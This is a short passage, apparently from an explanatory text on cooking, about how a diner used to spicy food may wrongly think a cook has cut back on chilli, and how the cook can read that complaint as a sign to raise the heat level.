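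Even a mistaken explanation can help. Someone who has adapted to the heat may not realise it, and may complain that the cook has started using less chilli. The cook knows it hasn't, so the complaint is a good reason to try level 3 next.
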